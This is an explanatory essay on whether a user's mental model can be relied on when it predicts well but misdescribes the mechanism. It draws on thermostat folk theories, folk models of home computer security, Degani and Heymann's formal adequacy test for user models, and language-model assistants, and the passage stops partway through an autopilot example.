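# Whether it is safe to rely on a user model of an AI system that predicts well but is wrong about how the system works

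## User models, design models and what the system shows

A user model, or mental model, is what a person believes about how a system behaves and why. People form models of calculators, refrigerators and chatbots mostly by using these systems, and they use the models to decide what to do next. Psychologists and interface designers have studied these beliefs since at least the early 1980s, and have repeatedly found that a user model can predict a machine's behaviour well enough for daily use while being wrong about how the machine works. Whether a person can safely act on such a model depends on the machine, the task and the kind of error in the model.

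In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer (2025) describes an eighteen-person study of TellTime, an experimental calendar. The user talks about the day, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) turns the talk into calendar entries. One participant, drawing on experience with Zoom's automatic transcripts, assumed a need to "speak like a computer". Another felt obliged to report the day strictly in order, though with a person they would have mentioned events as they came to mind. Both were wrong about the system, which generally coped well with long narratives full of side remarks and corrections. But a user who speaks in clipped phrases and sees the right entries appear has a model that keeps predicting correctly, and nothing on the screen will show that it is wrong. The harm here is minor, just some stilted speech. A user who wrongly believed that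 the calendar always asks before deleting anything might have seen correct predictions for just as long, and could then have lost a month of records.

### The designer, the user and the system image

Most of the vocabulary comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he distinguishes two descriptions of a target system, *t*. Teachers, designers or engineers invent the conceptual model, C(*t*), which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model, M(*t*), is what a particular user has in mind, and it develops as they use the system. A researcher who studies users works with C(M(*t*)), a conception of the user's mental model, and has to observe people to get it right.

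Three years later, in *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) took up the question of how M(*t*) comes to resemble C(*t*), if it ever does. He calls the designer's conception the design model, and he calls the knobs, displays, keyboards, manuals, help facilities and error messages the system image. Users never see the design model. They build their own model by interpreting the system image, using whatever they remember of similar machines (the Zoom transcripts, in the TellTime case). A designer can therefore help users understand the product only by working on the system image.

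Norman's own refrigerator is an example of a misleading system image. It had two compartments and two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food, which suggested two independent cooling units. It actually had one cooling unit and one thermostat. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so adjusting either one changed both temperatures, and the manual told owners to wait 24 hours for the result. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman admits that he could not set the temperatures even after working out the correct model, because nothing on the appliance showed which control did which job.

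This scheme assumes that somebody has an adequate design model, which is doubtful for language models. Hoefer points out that developers often keep training details secret, that even openly published models are very hard to interpret, that similar requests can produce different outputs, and that a supplier can replace the underlying model while the interface stays the same. Chatbots are also highly general-purpose, and Norman warned in 1986 that a coherent design model is fairly easy to devise for a spreadsheet but "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an unlimited set of users.

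An AI assistant's system image is also unusual because it includes whatever the assistant outputs about itself. Those sentences come from the same process as all its other text, so they may not have been checked by anyone who knows the design. Even the casing can affect how people understand a system. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives the example of Be the Beat, a boombox built on a language model that creates music to suit the user's dancing. According to the paper, people form quite different mental models of it than of a conversational agent, although the underlying technology is of the same kind.

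### What users' models are like

Norman's 1983 chapter is based largely on watching people use machines. He found that users' models are incomplete and that people have trouble "running" them, meaning working out in their heads what the machine will do. They forget details, especially of devices they have not used for a while, and confuse similar devices. They also keep habits they know are unnecessary and will do extra physical work to think less.

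Norman gave experienced calculator users arithmetic problems, asked them to think aloud, and questioned them afterwards. Of the calculator types he studied, only the simple four-function machine needed clearing before a new problem. People cleared all of them, often several times, and gave explanations such as "you never know—sometimes it doesn't register". One woman wrote down partial results that the machine could have stored, because she was afraid of wiping the memory by accident. Norman calls some of this behaviour superstition, meaning a rule that seems to work for reasons the user cannot give, but he also defends it. Pressing CLEAR too often takes almost no effort, works on every calculator and guards against slips. Users who misunderstand the mechanism, or have no idea of it, may therefore still be following a sensible policy, partly because the error makes them more cautious.

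Norman therefore accepts that a user's model will usually be wrong on technical points, and asks only that it be "functional". A model's purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate what the system will do, and he expects people to keep modifying their model until it gives a workable result. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) similarly describes users of generative AI as building their working strategies on mental models that are often technically inaccurate.

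"Workable" is a weaker test than it sounds, though, because a person who has reached a workable result has little reason to look further. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research from the late 1980s, reports that Mayer and Bayman asked students experienced with calculators to predict the outcome of sequences of key presses. The predictions varied considerably. Some students expected the calculator to evaluate a sum when the user pressed a number, others only at the plus key or the equals key. One reason may be that people regularly use only a small part of a system. In one study in the same review, 20 of the 400 commands in the Unix operating system made up about 70 per cent of use.

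Another reason is that users can test a model only where the machine shows them something. Norman requires what he calls observability, meaning that the parts of the model the user can inspect should correspond to parts of the system the user can observe. The review gives an example where this requirement was not met. A student concluded that the plus and equals keys on a calculator did nothing, because pressing them did not visibly change the display.

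Users don't always revise their model of a system when they see evidence against it. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, research on forgiveness between people and machines found that users who regard a system as a social actor capable of "missteps" excuse its errors and keep a model that those errors should have made them reconsider. Using a system may therefore not correct a bad model of it.

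### Functional and structural models

A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how it works inside. (Norman uses "functional" differently, to mean that the model does its job.) *Functional & Structural Mental Models* (2024), an essay that takes this distinction from Andrea diSessa's book *Changing Minds*, begins with the example of a microwave oven. A person can understand the oven as a list of the foods it has settings for and cook with it for years. Someone who knows that the oven heats food mainly by agitating the water in it has the beginnings of a structural model, and can work out why a dry cracker stays cool, which the list of settings doesn't explain.

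*Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, presents the usual view that functional models are good for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, and that structural models are hard to acquire from use alone. Norman took a similar view in a 1986 chapter, where he wrote that understanding the system is probably important only during learning and trouble-shooting, but is essential then, and that experts can usually do without it. People can acquire structural models through instruction. In the experiment reported in *Tell me more?*, participants received structural knowledge of a music recommender and quickly built sound models of its reasoning.

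*Beyond Anthropomorphism* sets a functional standard for language models, under which users should be able to anticipate how the system will respond without needing details of its internal mechanics. A purely functional user model makes no claim about how the system works, so it cannot be wrong about that, however badly it predicts. Few people have purely functional models. The TellTime participant who spoke like a computer did so "in order for it to be able to know", which implies a simple theory of how the calendar processes speech.

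### Three things that people call wrong

Designers and psychologists apply the word "wrong" to user models that differ a good deal in how they can hurt the user.

A simplified model leaves out detail but contains nothing false about the mechanism. For example, a bather may know that one pipe brings hot water, another brings cold, and the mix sets the temperature, but not know about the boiler, the valves or the water pressure. The bather's model will fail when one of the missing parts starts to matter, such as when the boiler runs out of hot water, but the bather can fix the model by adding to it, without correcting what is already there. There is a formal answer to how much detail a user can leave out before a model becomes inadequate for a given task.

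A mechanistically wrong model is false about the parts or causes that produce the behaviour, however well it predicts. Norman gives the example of someone who reads e-mail on a phone and believes that the messages are stored there, though they are often on a distant server. The belief predicts correctly every day until the connection drops. Then the text is still on the screen, but the user can neither save it nor fetch anything new, and the model doesn't explain why. Norman classes this as a simplified model, and adds that such models are valuable only while their assumptions hold. But the user's model does more than leave something out, because it puts the messages in the wrong place. Norman's refrigerator also suggested a mechanistically wrong model, but that one failed almost at once. The e-mail reader's model, like some false theories of the home thermostat, is more dangerous because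 it works.

A person with an "as if" model uses a picture of how a system works without claiming that the picture is true. For example, many people who drag documents into folders on a computer screen would agree that there are no folders inside the machine. Another user may drag documents in the same way but take the picture literally, and so expect a very large file to take a long time to move to a neighbouring folder. On most computers it does not, because the machine changes the record of where the file belongs and leaves the data where it is. The two users act alike and make the same predictions nearly all the time, but they differ in how far they rely on the picture to answer questions it was not meant for.

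A user who treats a model only "as if" it were true can still make wrong predictions. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* uses the term "surrogate" for a perfect "as if" model, which mimics the target's input and output exactly and assumes nothing about the process in between. The review says it is doubtful that people have surrogates in their heads even for simple devices, since a researcher who tried to write one for a pocket calculator found it very difficult. People use looser comparisons instead. Newcomers to word processing in the 1980s spontaneously treated the program as a typewriter. Presumably none of them thought there was a typewriter inside, but they still made mistakes with the return key, which works differently on the two machines.

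Users' "as if" models of assistants are often hard to tell from literal ones, because people use the same words for both. Someone who says a chatbot "wants" to please may mean that it has desires, or only that it behaves as if it did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes reserving words like "belief" and "desire" for carefully specified functional roles. It also offers a sensible test for when loose talk becomes an error, which is that a claim is a misconception when it blurs a distinction that matters and invites a mistaken inference about the system.

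### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or on what one expects the system to do, without checking. Overreliance is relying on the system when it is wrong.

Trust and reliance can easily differ. Norman's calculator users distrusted their machines, or their own understanding of them, but kept using them for calculations. A manager may express great confidence in an assistant and still have someone check every figure in its reports. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs", which measures an attitude. To measure reliance, a researcher has to observe what people do with a system's answers, preferably with some wrong answers among the right ones. Safety depends on what people do,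 because a false belief causes no damage unless someone acts on it.

### How a language-model assistant works

A language-model assistant starts as a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, until a helpful reply is the likely continuation of a question. When a user sends a message, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software usually draws one at random from the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

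The model generates text using its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text it is currently given, up to a maximum length. Its parameters do not normally change during a conversation, and nothing carries over to the next one unless other software saves notes and adds them to the new context.

That other software is a large part of the product. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists tools, document retrieval and external memory among the things that shape a deployed assistant's behavior. A belief that is false of the model can therefore be true of the product. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* includes a comprehension quiz in which "by using search engines" is a wrong answer to how language models generate text, yet many assistants search the web before they reply.

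## Wrong theories that work: thermostats and home computer security

The best-known model that works despite being wrong about the mechanism is a belief about the home thermostat. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two quite different theories of how the thermostat works. He calls both folk theories because ordinary people share them and pick them up from experience and conversation, not from textbooks or experiments. Thermostats suited his study because nobody has to learn about them at school, many people adjust them more than once a day, and using one means turning a single dial, which an instrument can record.

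### The valve theory and the feedback theory

According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at one constant speed, so the thermostat controls only how long it runs. Heating engineers told Kempton that this theory was simplified but essentially correct.

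According to the valve theory, the thermostat dial controls how fast the furnace produces heat, much as a tap controls the flow of water. On this theory, the house stays at an even temperature only because someone has found the setting at which heat enters as fast as it leaks out. The theory is false of an ordinary home furnace, because the thermostat contains a temperature-sensitive switch that can only be on or off.

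Kempton's clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When asked for similar devices, he named electric mixers and water taps, but he called light switches "more binary". Bill said he was ignorant about thermostats, yet he had a detailed theory that fitted both his habits and his childhood memories of warm air vents. During the interview he remembered that his parents' furnace turned itself on and off at night. He worked out a partial feedback theory to explain this, but applied it only to a more sophisticated kind of thermostat. Seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten the theory and had probably gone back to using the dial as before.

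Three other people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince a husband or wife that turning up the dial does not heat the house faster. Kempton's explanation is that they were trying to correct a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory. Their spouses did not know they had a theory, and it already worked well enough.

Kempton had only rough evidence of how common the valve theory was. Of the 12 informants in his focused interviews, two gave the full theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 newly built houses, 62 per cent of residents said that a cold house would reach the desired temperature sooner if they turned the thermostat up full. In another study, researchers asked 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, how they would set the thermostat to heat a cold house as quickly as possible. Between 24 and 46 per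 cent said they would set it above the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first. From this evidence, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The samples were small, and the Welsh and American questions tested only one of the theory's consequences. The students' answers also varied so much with the earlier questions that some students may have had no settled theory. Kempton suspected that most people hold a mixture of the valve and feedback theories.

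Kempton looked for evidence of behaviour in thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had recorded every hour for two years in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses. One family changed the setting mainly when its activities changed, such as in the morning, at noon and in the early evening. Another changed it at least hourly whenever somebody was awake, over a range from 61 to 85°F. He proposed that the second family held the valve theory, but he had no interviews with anyone in the 26 houses, and he conceded that quarrels over the right temperature could produce the same record.

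Kempton partly filled this gap in a companion paper, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, which matched interviews with instrument readings from the same houses, seven of them in Michigan. A couple in their early sixties kept to fixed settings, about 62°F at night and 70 or 72°F when at home, and the husband explained the thermostat in terms of feedback. In another house, Jonelle lived with her mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors. After her first interview, Kempton expected the thermostat settings to follow a regular daily pattern, but the instruments recorded a range of 50 to 86°F within a week. Jonelle knew that the furnace came back on when the house cooled, but she also spoke of a "high heat" that came out at higher settings, and compared it to preheating an oven. In both houses the theory fitted the behaviour, though Kempton says that two cases cannot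 prove that one caused the other.

### Three predictions

In cold weather, a valve theorist expects the house to get colder and turns up the dial, while a feedback theorist expects the thermostat to compensate and sees no need to touch the dial. But cold air leaks into many houses and heat reaches their rooms unevenly, so the outlying rooms get colder even though the room with the thermostat does not. Kempton therefore credits the valve theorist with the right action.

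On entering a cold house, a valve theorist turns the dial well above the temperature they want and turns it down later. This can make them comfortable sooner, although the air takes just as long to reach 68°F, since the furnace runs at the same speed whether the dial is at 68 or 85. A person who has just come in from the cold still feels cold when the air first reaches its normal temperature. Their clothes and skin have yet to warm up, and they lose heat by radiation to walls and furniture, which warm more slowly than the air. A spell of hotter air makes up for this. Kempton did not calculate the size of the effect, and he says that a full analysis would have to.

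These two cases may not favour the valve theory as much as Kempton suggests. Someone who holds the feedback theory can also feel chilled, set the thermostat to 74°F for half an hour, and turn it down afterwards, or turn it up because the back bedroom is cold. The valve theory does make these actions obvious, which helps people who do not want to think about heating.

Fuel use is the most interesting of the three. Valve theorists expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does. They think this is because a valve has opened wider, when the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls, windows and roof. In the engineering model, which Kempton sets out in the companion paper, the loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures:

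rate of heat loss = *k* × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

Here *k* depends on the size and insulation of the house. If it is 35°F outside, a house at 65°F loses heat at a rate of 30*k*, and a house at 55°F loses a third less, 20*k*.

One informant told Kempton that her husband disagreed with her about turning the heat down at night. He argued that everything in the house would cool to 55°F, and that warming it back up to 65°F would take more fuel than leaving the thermostat alone. He was right that the furnace has to work hard in the morning. But once the house is back at 65°F, the furnace has supplied only as much heat over the whole cycle as the house has lost. A cooler house loses less heat, so turning the thermostat down at night saves fuel. The husband got the wrong answer even though he had the more accurate theory of the thermostat.

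The husband's feedback theory was simplified but true as far as it went, and Kempton traces his mistake to the lack of a theory of heat loss to go with it. A valve theorist doesn't need one to conclude that a lower setting uses less fuel, because that follows directly from the picture of a valve. But a valve theorist could still make the husband's mistake, by reasoning that the valve will have to be wide open all morning to make up for the night. Kempton showed that, in this case, the quickest inference from the false theory is correct, while a tempting inference from the truer one is wrong.

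### What the valve theory costs, and why Kempton still had doubts about it

The valve theory's main drawback is extra effort, because its holders keep adjusting a thermostat that would regulate the temperature on its own. They also waste fuel if they turn it up and forget to turn it down. But Kempton found no evidence that Jonelle's household wasted energy. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the dial at a single, slightly higher setting all day. Jonelle's method worked because somebody was usually at home to turn the heat down.

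A false theory can also do no harm because its holder never gets a chance to act on it. In the companion paper, the householders who gave clear answers believed that a house loses heat in proportion to its volume, when the loss actually depends on its outer surface. Their belief implies that closing off a room with no outside walls would save fuel. But American family houses rarely have large rooms of that kind, and Kempton could not measure any effect on behaviour. He notes that the belief could still mislead someone deciding whether to close off a room with one outside wall or a slightly smaller room with three.

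Kempton concluded that "the jury is still out" on whether to convert valve theorists. Converts would spend less time at the dial and occasionally save fuel. But some of them might reason like the husband and give up night setback, which Kempton thought would be an "immensely larger penalty". He estimated that changes in how Americans used their thermostats had been saving about $5 billion a year since the 1973 oil embargo.

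He nevertheless gave two reasons for converting people to the feedback theory. They tended to choose it themselves when they could see how the system worked, and it is easier to repair when it fails. The husband can add heat loss to his theory and keep everything he already believes, but Bill has to give his up and accept that the thermostat is an automatic switch and not a valve. Until then he can only patch it. Bill had in fact found a patch, since he felt that turning the dial up high was "sinful" and that he ought to choose the final temperature and bear the cold while the house warmed up. When he followed this rule, he used the thermostat exactly as a feedback theorist would, but the rule could not help him with any other question about heating.

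Whether the valve theory is false also depends on the furnace. *thermostats mental models and physics*, a 2013 blog post, points out that some high-efficiency furnaces have a gas valve that adjusts the rate of burning, and calls this a "comeback" for the valve theory at home. A household's unchanged belief in the theory could therefore become partly true when somebody replaces the furnace.

### Later British studies

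Kempton's argument relies on a link between people's beliefs about the thermostat and how they use it. British researchers have since found that this link is weaker than his examples suggest. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, interviewed six people living in matched university houses in Southampton. Four described the thermostat in terms of feedback, one had a variant of the valve theory, and one left the thermostat out altogether. The sample was small and all six came from warm countries where central heating is uncommon, so these proportions are a poor guide to the wider public.

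The individual cases in Revell's doctoral thesis are more useful than the totals. One woman had a clear feedback theory, but she and her husband kept changing each other's settings. He turned the heat up while he studied downstairs, but she wanted it down while she exercised or slept upstairs. Revell notes that an observer who saw only the settings would have taken her for a valve theorist. She also thought the thermostat measured the temperature of the whole house, when it measured only the hall's, and she did not know she could adjust each radiator separately.

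Another woman believed that each setting made the boiler heat a fixed volume of water, with higher settings heating more. Her account included no temperature sensor. But she expected the house to have reached the right temperature by the time the boiler switched off, so she left the thermostat at one setting, as someone who held the feedback theory might.

The participant who left the thermostat out of her model had the most trouble. When she used a button to turn on the heating outside its scheduled hours, it went off again after about 15 minutes. "It doesn't obey me," she told Revell. The hall had probably reached the thermostat's setting, but she could not have worked this out from her model. She used a portable electric heater for extra warmth, whereas a user who holds the valve theory would at least have known which dial to turn.

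*Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) draws on far more behavioural data, a year of settings from smart radiator valves in 47 care-home flats. In 24.5 per cent of the flats the residents hardly touched the controls, and in 26.5 per cent they followed strategies of their own, which the researchers took as a sign that they did not understand the controls. Residents in the remaining 49 per cent adjusted the settings when the outdoor temperature changed, and Aragon and colleagues compare them to households with a feedback theory. The comparison is odd, because Kempton gave turning up the heat in cold weather as an example of what a valve theorist does and a feedback theorist sees no reason to do. The study is good evidence that people use the same controls in very different ways, but it is hard to infer their theories of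 heating from a record of settings.

People also apply their old theories to new equipment. Bremer, in *When mental models grow (c)old*, reviews a study in which fourteen people responded to scenarios about an automated heating system. In one scenario, the system turned off the heating because demand on the energy network was high, and seven participants wanted to override it, for example by raising the temperature. In another, the system warmed a room in advance so that it would be comfortable when people arrived, and nine tried to lower the target temperature. They were using the controls as they would with an ordinary thermostat and did not take into account that this system plans ahead.

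### Folk models of viruses and hackers

Most people who look after a home computer, like most who use a thermostat, have had no training. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) asked home users what they thought threatened their computers. He identified eight folk models, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of hackers. He showed how people used these models to decide what security software to use and which expert advice they could ignore.

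Some users knew only that viruses were bad. Some thought a virus was very buggy software that causes trouble only if the owner downloads and runs it. Others believed that mischief-makers wrote viruses to annoy people by crashing computers or deleting files, or that criminals wrote them to steal personal and financial information. Some saw hackers as young show-offs who vandalise computers as others spray graffiti, or as burglars who break into any convenient machine to look for bank details. Others thought hackers were professionals who target only rich or important people, or skilled contractors who steal large databases for criminals.

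Each of these models fits some real attacks, but each also gives its holder a reason to skip some of the standard advice. Someone who thinks a virus is a bad program that the owner has to install can conclude that a careful owner doesn't need antivirus software. Someone who thinks viruses delete files has a reason to keep backups, but someone who thinks criminals use viruses to copy bank details may not bother, since a backup wouldn't stop them. The belief that hackers pursue the rich, or large databases, is the most comforting, because a person with an ordinary income and laptop can conclude that nobody would want to break in and that they don't need firewalls or security updates.

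Home computer users, like thermostat users, can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Wash and Rader (2011) argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that "wrong" mental models sometimes lead to good security decisions, and that researchers should look for ways to encourage such models instead of trying to turn every user into an expert. Someone who imagines burglars trying every door on the street may well choose a strong password and install updates promptly, even though attacks on computers don't work much like burglary.

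Some evidence suggests that a vague model is worse than a definite one. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about their beliefs and habits. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they took protective action. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that the beliefs caused the behavior. Still, it counts against the idea that the users with the fewest false beliefs are the safest, because a user with no beliefs about hackers has no false ones.

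### Why an adversary changes the problem

Home computer security differs from heating because attackers can exploit what users' theories leave out. Wash writes that botnets "cleverly take advantage of gaps in these models". A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over and uses together to attack somebody else. The owner of one of these computers may lose no files or money and may notice nothing. A user who expects vandalism will see no damage, and one who worries about burglars will guard their bank details, which the attacker may not want. The belief that hackers target only the rich is the most useful to the attacker, who wants large numbers of ordinary computers because they are connected to the internet and poorly defended.

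The expected harm from a wrong model is the sum, over all the situations the user may meet, of each situation's probability times the harm the error does there. For someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve, those probabilities depend on the weather, the house and the family's habits, not on what that person believes. They stay roughly the same from one winter to the next, so a person whose model has worked for years has already met most of the situations they will face. In home computer security, an attacker can change the probabilities. A mistake that would matter once in ten thousand ordinary uses of a computer may matter every day once somebody has found a way to profit from it.

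Attackers don't need to study folk models to do this. They can try many methods and keep the ones that work, and the most effective will tend to be those that users don't expect or can't see. Shared folk models make this easier, because a method that gets past one person who holds a given model will probably get past most of the others. If half of all Americans misunderstand their thermostats in the same way, they make many unnecessary adjustments. But an attacker can build a botnet from the computers people leave undefended if half of them think their computers aren't worth attacking.

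This also affects people who do the right thing for a wrong reason. The valve theorist who turns down the heat at night will keep saving fuel, because warm houses will always lose heat faster than cool ones. A computer user who avoids disreputable websites because he thinks viruses come from them is safer only while attackers keep to those websites. Attackers can move to e-mail attachments or to a respectable site with a security flaw, and they have a reason to move once enough people avoid the disreputable ones.

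A computer owner is also less likely to find out that their model is wrong. Someone who mismanages a furnace feels cold or gets a large bill, and can try something else. When a botnet uses a home computer to attack a stranger, most of the harm falls on the stranger, and the owner's model still correctly predicts that the computer will start up, open e-mail and play films.

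## When a simplified model is good enough for a task

Any definition of safe reliance has to specify which distinctions matter for the task. For the owner of a computer in a botnet, what matters is whether the computer has been hijacked.

A user model is safe to rely on for a given task if it meets two conditions. First, the user can always tell which class of situation the system is in and which it is about to enter, using the classes that matter for the task. Second, the model covers everything the system can do that the user can observe. A driver may need to know only whether the car is in low, medium or high gear, and a pilot may need to know only whether the aircraft is controlling its own speed. Because the classes depend on the task, a model that is safe for one task can be unsafe for another.

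This definition follows a test devised by Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel.

### Running the machine and the model in step

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann describe both the machine and the user model as state machines. A state machine is a list of conditions, called states, with rules for moving between them. Each rule pairs an event, such as a button press or an automatic shut-off, with the state that follows. The task divides the machine's states into classes, such as legal and illegal.

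The user cannot see every event. The interface may show an event individually, show only that one of several events has happened (such as a single beep for three different faults), or not show it at all. The user model must make a corresponding change whenever the interface shows that the machine has changed state, and stay in the same state when the machine's change is hidden.

The test starts both state machines together and follows every possible sequence of events, keeping a record of pairs (*q*, *p*), where *q* is the machine's actual state and *p* is the state of the user model. It looks for two kinds of trouble:

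- In an error state, *q* belongs to one class and *p* indicates another. The user believes that the system is in an acceptable condition and it is not, or the reverse.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a move that the interface would show, but the user model has no such move from *p*. The system can do something that, according to the model, cannot happen.

If the test finds no error states or blocking states, the model is adequate for the task. Degani and Heymann introduce the test with a five-state machine and a three-state user model, with one of the machine's five events hidden from the user. Running the two together produces eleven pairs of states, including an error state and a blocking state. Their example consists of numbers, letters and arrows, so an invented machine of the same size may be easier to follow.

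Suppose an oil-filled radiator has one button and no display. Its owner has plugged it into an old extension lead that can carry the current for the low setting but not the high one. The task is to keep the radiator from running on high, so state 5 is the only illegal state.

| State of the radiator | Effect of pressing the button | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off and cold | Goes to low (3) | Nothing |
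| 2. Off but still hot | Goes to low (3) | Cools down silently (1) |
| 3. On low, warming up | Turns off (2) | Clicks when it is warm (4) |
| 4. On low, warm | Goes to high (5) | Nothing |
| 5. On high | Turns off (2) | Chimes after ten minutes and turns off (2) |

The owner can also turn the radiator off from any state at the wall, and it stays off when the power returns.

Most people would probably form a model with three states: off, warming up and warm. In this model, the button switches the radiator between on and off, and the click marks the change from warming up to warm. Anyone who uses the radiator for a few minutes at a time and turns it off before the click could hold this model for years without making a wrong prediction.

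The test finds the fault in three steps. The owner presses the button, which puts the radiator in state 3 and the model in "warming up". The radiator clicks, which moves it to state 4 and the model to "warm". The owner presses the button again to turn the radiator off, and the model moves to "off", but the radiator moves to high. This is an error state, and the owner can't detect it by touch because this kind of radiator stays hot long after it is turned off. Ten minutes later the radiator chimes. The model has no rule for a chime from a radiator that is off, so this pair of radiator and model states is also a blocking state. The chime gives the owner a reason to doubt the model, but by then the extension lead has been overloaded for ten minutes.

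Another three-state model passes. Its states are "a press is harmless", "a press is dangerous" and "on high". The radiator starts in the harmless state and stays there until it clicks, however often the owner presses the button. After the click a press is dangerous, and the owner should use the wall switch. Pressing the button then puts the radiator on high until the next press, the chime or the use of the wall switch. When this model runs alongside the radiator, only five pairs of states can occur, and none of them is an error state or a blocking state.

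The model that passes is in some ways cruder than the one that fails. It groups states 1, 2 and 3 together, so its user may not know whether the radiator is on. The user doesn't need to know that to protect the extension lead. But the model is no longer adequate if the owner goes on holiday and wants to be sure that the radiator is off.

### A car transmission

Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* gives a more realistic example, a simplified transmission with three speeds that the driver selects by pushing a lever up or down. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between internal torque modes, giving eight states in total: L1, L2 and L3 in low, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. The driver's task is to know which speed the car is in and which it will enter next.

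The obvious user model has three states: low, medium and high. Everything in it is true, since the transmission has these three speeds and the lever moves between them. But the model doesn't distinguish between the low states L1, L2 and L3. Pushing the lever up leads to medium from L1 or L2 but to high from L3, so a driver who knows only that the car is in low cannot predict which speed it will shift to.

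A designer might repair this by splitting low into two display modes. Pushing the lever up would lead to medium from LOW-1 and to high from LOW-2, and an automatic up-shift would change the display from LOW-1 to LOW-2. Heymann and Degani show that this repair fails after two events. The car starts in L1 and shifts automatically to L2, so the display changes to LOW-2. The driver then pushes the lever up, expecting high, but the transmission goes to M1, which is in medium.

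Trying one repair after another could take a long time, so Heymann and Degani provide a procedure for finding the smallest models that work. It asks, of every pair of machine states, whether a user could safely treat them as one:

1. Mark every pair whose members belong to different classes. The user must be able to tell these apart.
2. Look at each remaining pair. If the same event would take its two members to a pair that already has a mark, mark this pair too.
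3. Repeat the second step until it produces no new marks. The user can safely merge the pairs that are left.

Eight states make 28 pairs. In 21 of them the two states belong to different speeds, which leaves seven to examine. L3 cannot merge with L1 or L2, because pushing the lever up leads to high from L3 and to medium from the other two. L1 and L2 cannot merge either. Pushing the lever up leads to medium from both, but one automatic up-shift turns L1 into L2 and L2 into L3, and the procedure has already marked L2 and L3 as a pair that must stay separate. A driver who merged L1 and L2 would therefore be unable to tell, after one such shift, whether the lever led to medium or high. The four remaining pairs are M1 with M2 and the three combinations of H1, H2 and H3.

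The smallest correct model therefore has five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. The driver can ignore the torque modes in medium and high, but has to keep track of all three in low. This would be hard to guess from looking at the machine, and a designer who gave every speed the same level of detail would show the driver either too much or too little.

### Matching behaviour at the level of the task

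The test compares the classes the user expects with the classes the machine enters. It does not check whether the user model describes the mechanism correctly. Two people with quite different theories of what is inside a machine will both pass or both fail if they expect the same classes after the same events.

A simplified model can therefore be true and still not be good enough for a task. The three-speed model of the transmission leaves out detail and contains nothing false, but it fails. A model that is wrong about the mechanism can be good enough for some tasks. The valve theory of the thermostat works for choosing the night-time setting that uses less fuel, but not for predicting when a cold house will be warm.

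Heymann and Degani accept that their procedure may produce models that are unintuitive and hard to relate to the underlying machine. They reduce an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a user model with five states and 16 transitions. The reduction puts some of the machine's states in two groups at once, so what the user thinks the machine is doing can depend on how the machine reached its present state as well as on the state itself. Heymann and Degani still call such models correct and efficient, which is true by this test. But a person may find such a model hard to remember, and they leave human cognitive limits to a later stage of design.

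This weakens the test as a guide to safety. The test establishes whether a model contains enough information, but a person can have enough information and still not notice it or use it in time. A user whose model fails the test can also do well by avoiding the situations where the model is wrong. The radiator's owner would never overload the extension lead if they always used the wall switch, perhaps because they disliked buttons for no good reason. Norman's calculator users similarly protected themselves by pressing CLEAR more often than they needed to.

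Passing a test also shows only that a model is good enough for the task and machine tested. When either changes, a structural model helps. An owner who knows how the radiator's settings work can answer the holiday question at once, but one who has learned only when a press is dangerous has to start again.

### Error states in the cockpit

Degani and Heymann also applied the test to part of a real autopilot. They determined the machine's behavior by testing it extensively on a flight simulator, and took the user model from the aircraft's manual. They found a mismatch in "capture" mode, in which the autopilot levels the aircraft off at an altitude the pilot has selected. If the pilot selects a new altitude during capture, the autopilot may fly to it and level off, or it may continue at the current vertical speed with no set altitude at which to level off.

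According to the manual's model, the outcome depended on whether the new altitude was ahead of the aircraft or behind it, but the actual autopilot used the point where capture had begun instead of the aircraft's present position. The two rules differ only for altitudes in the narrow band between that point and the aircraft, so a pilot could follow the manual for a long time before selecting one.

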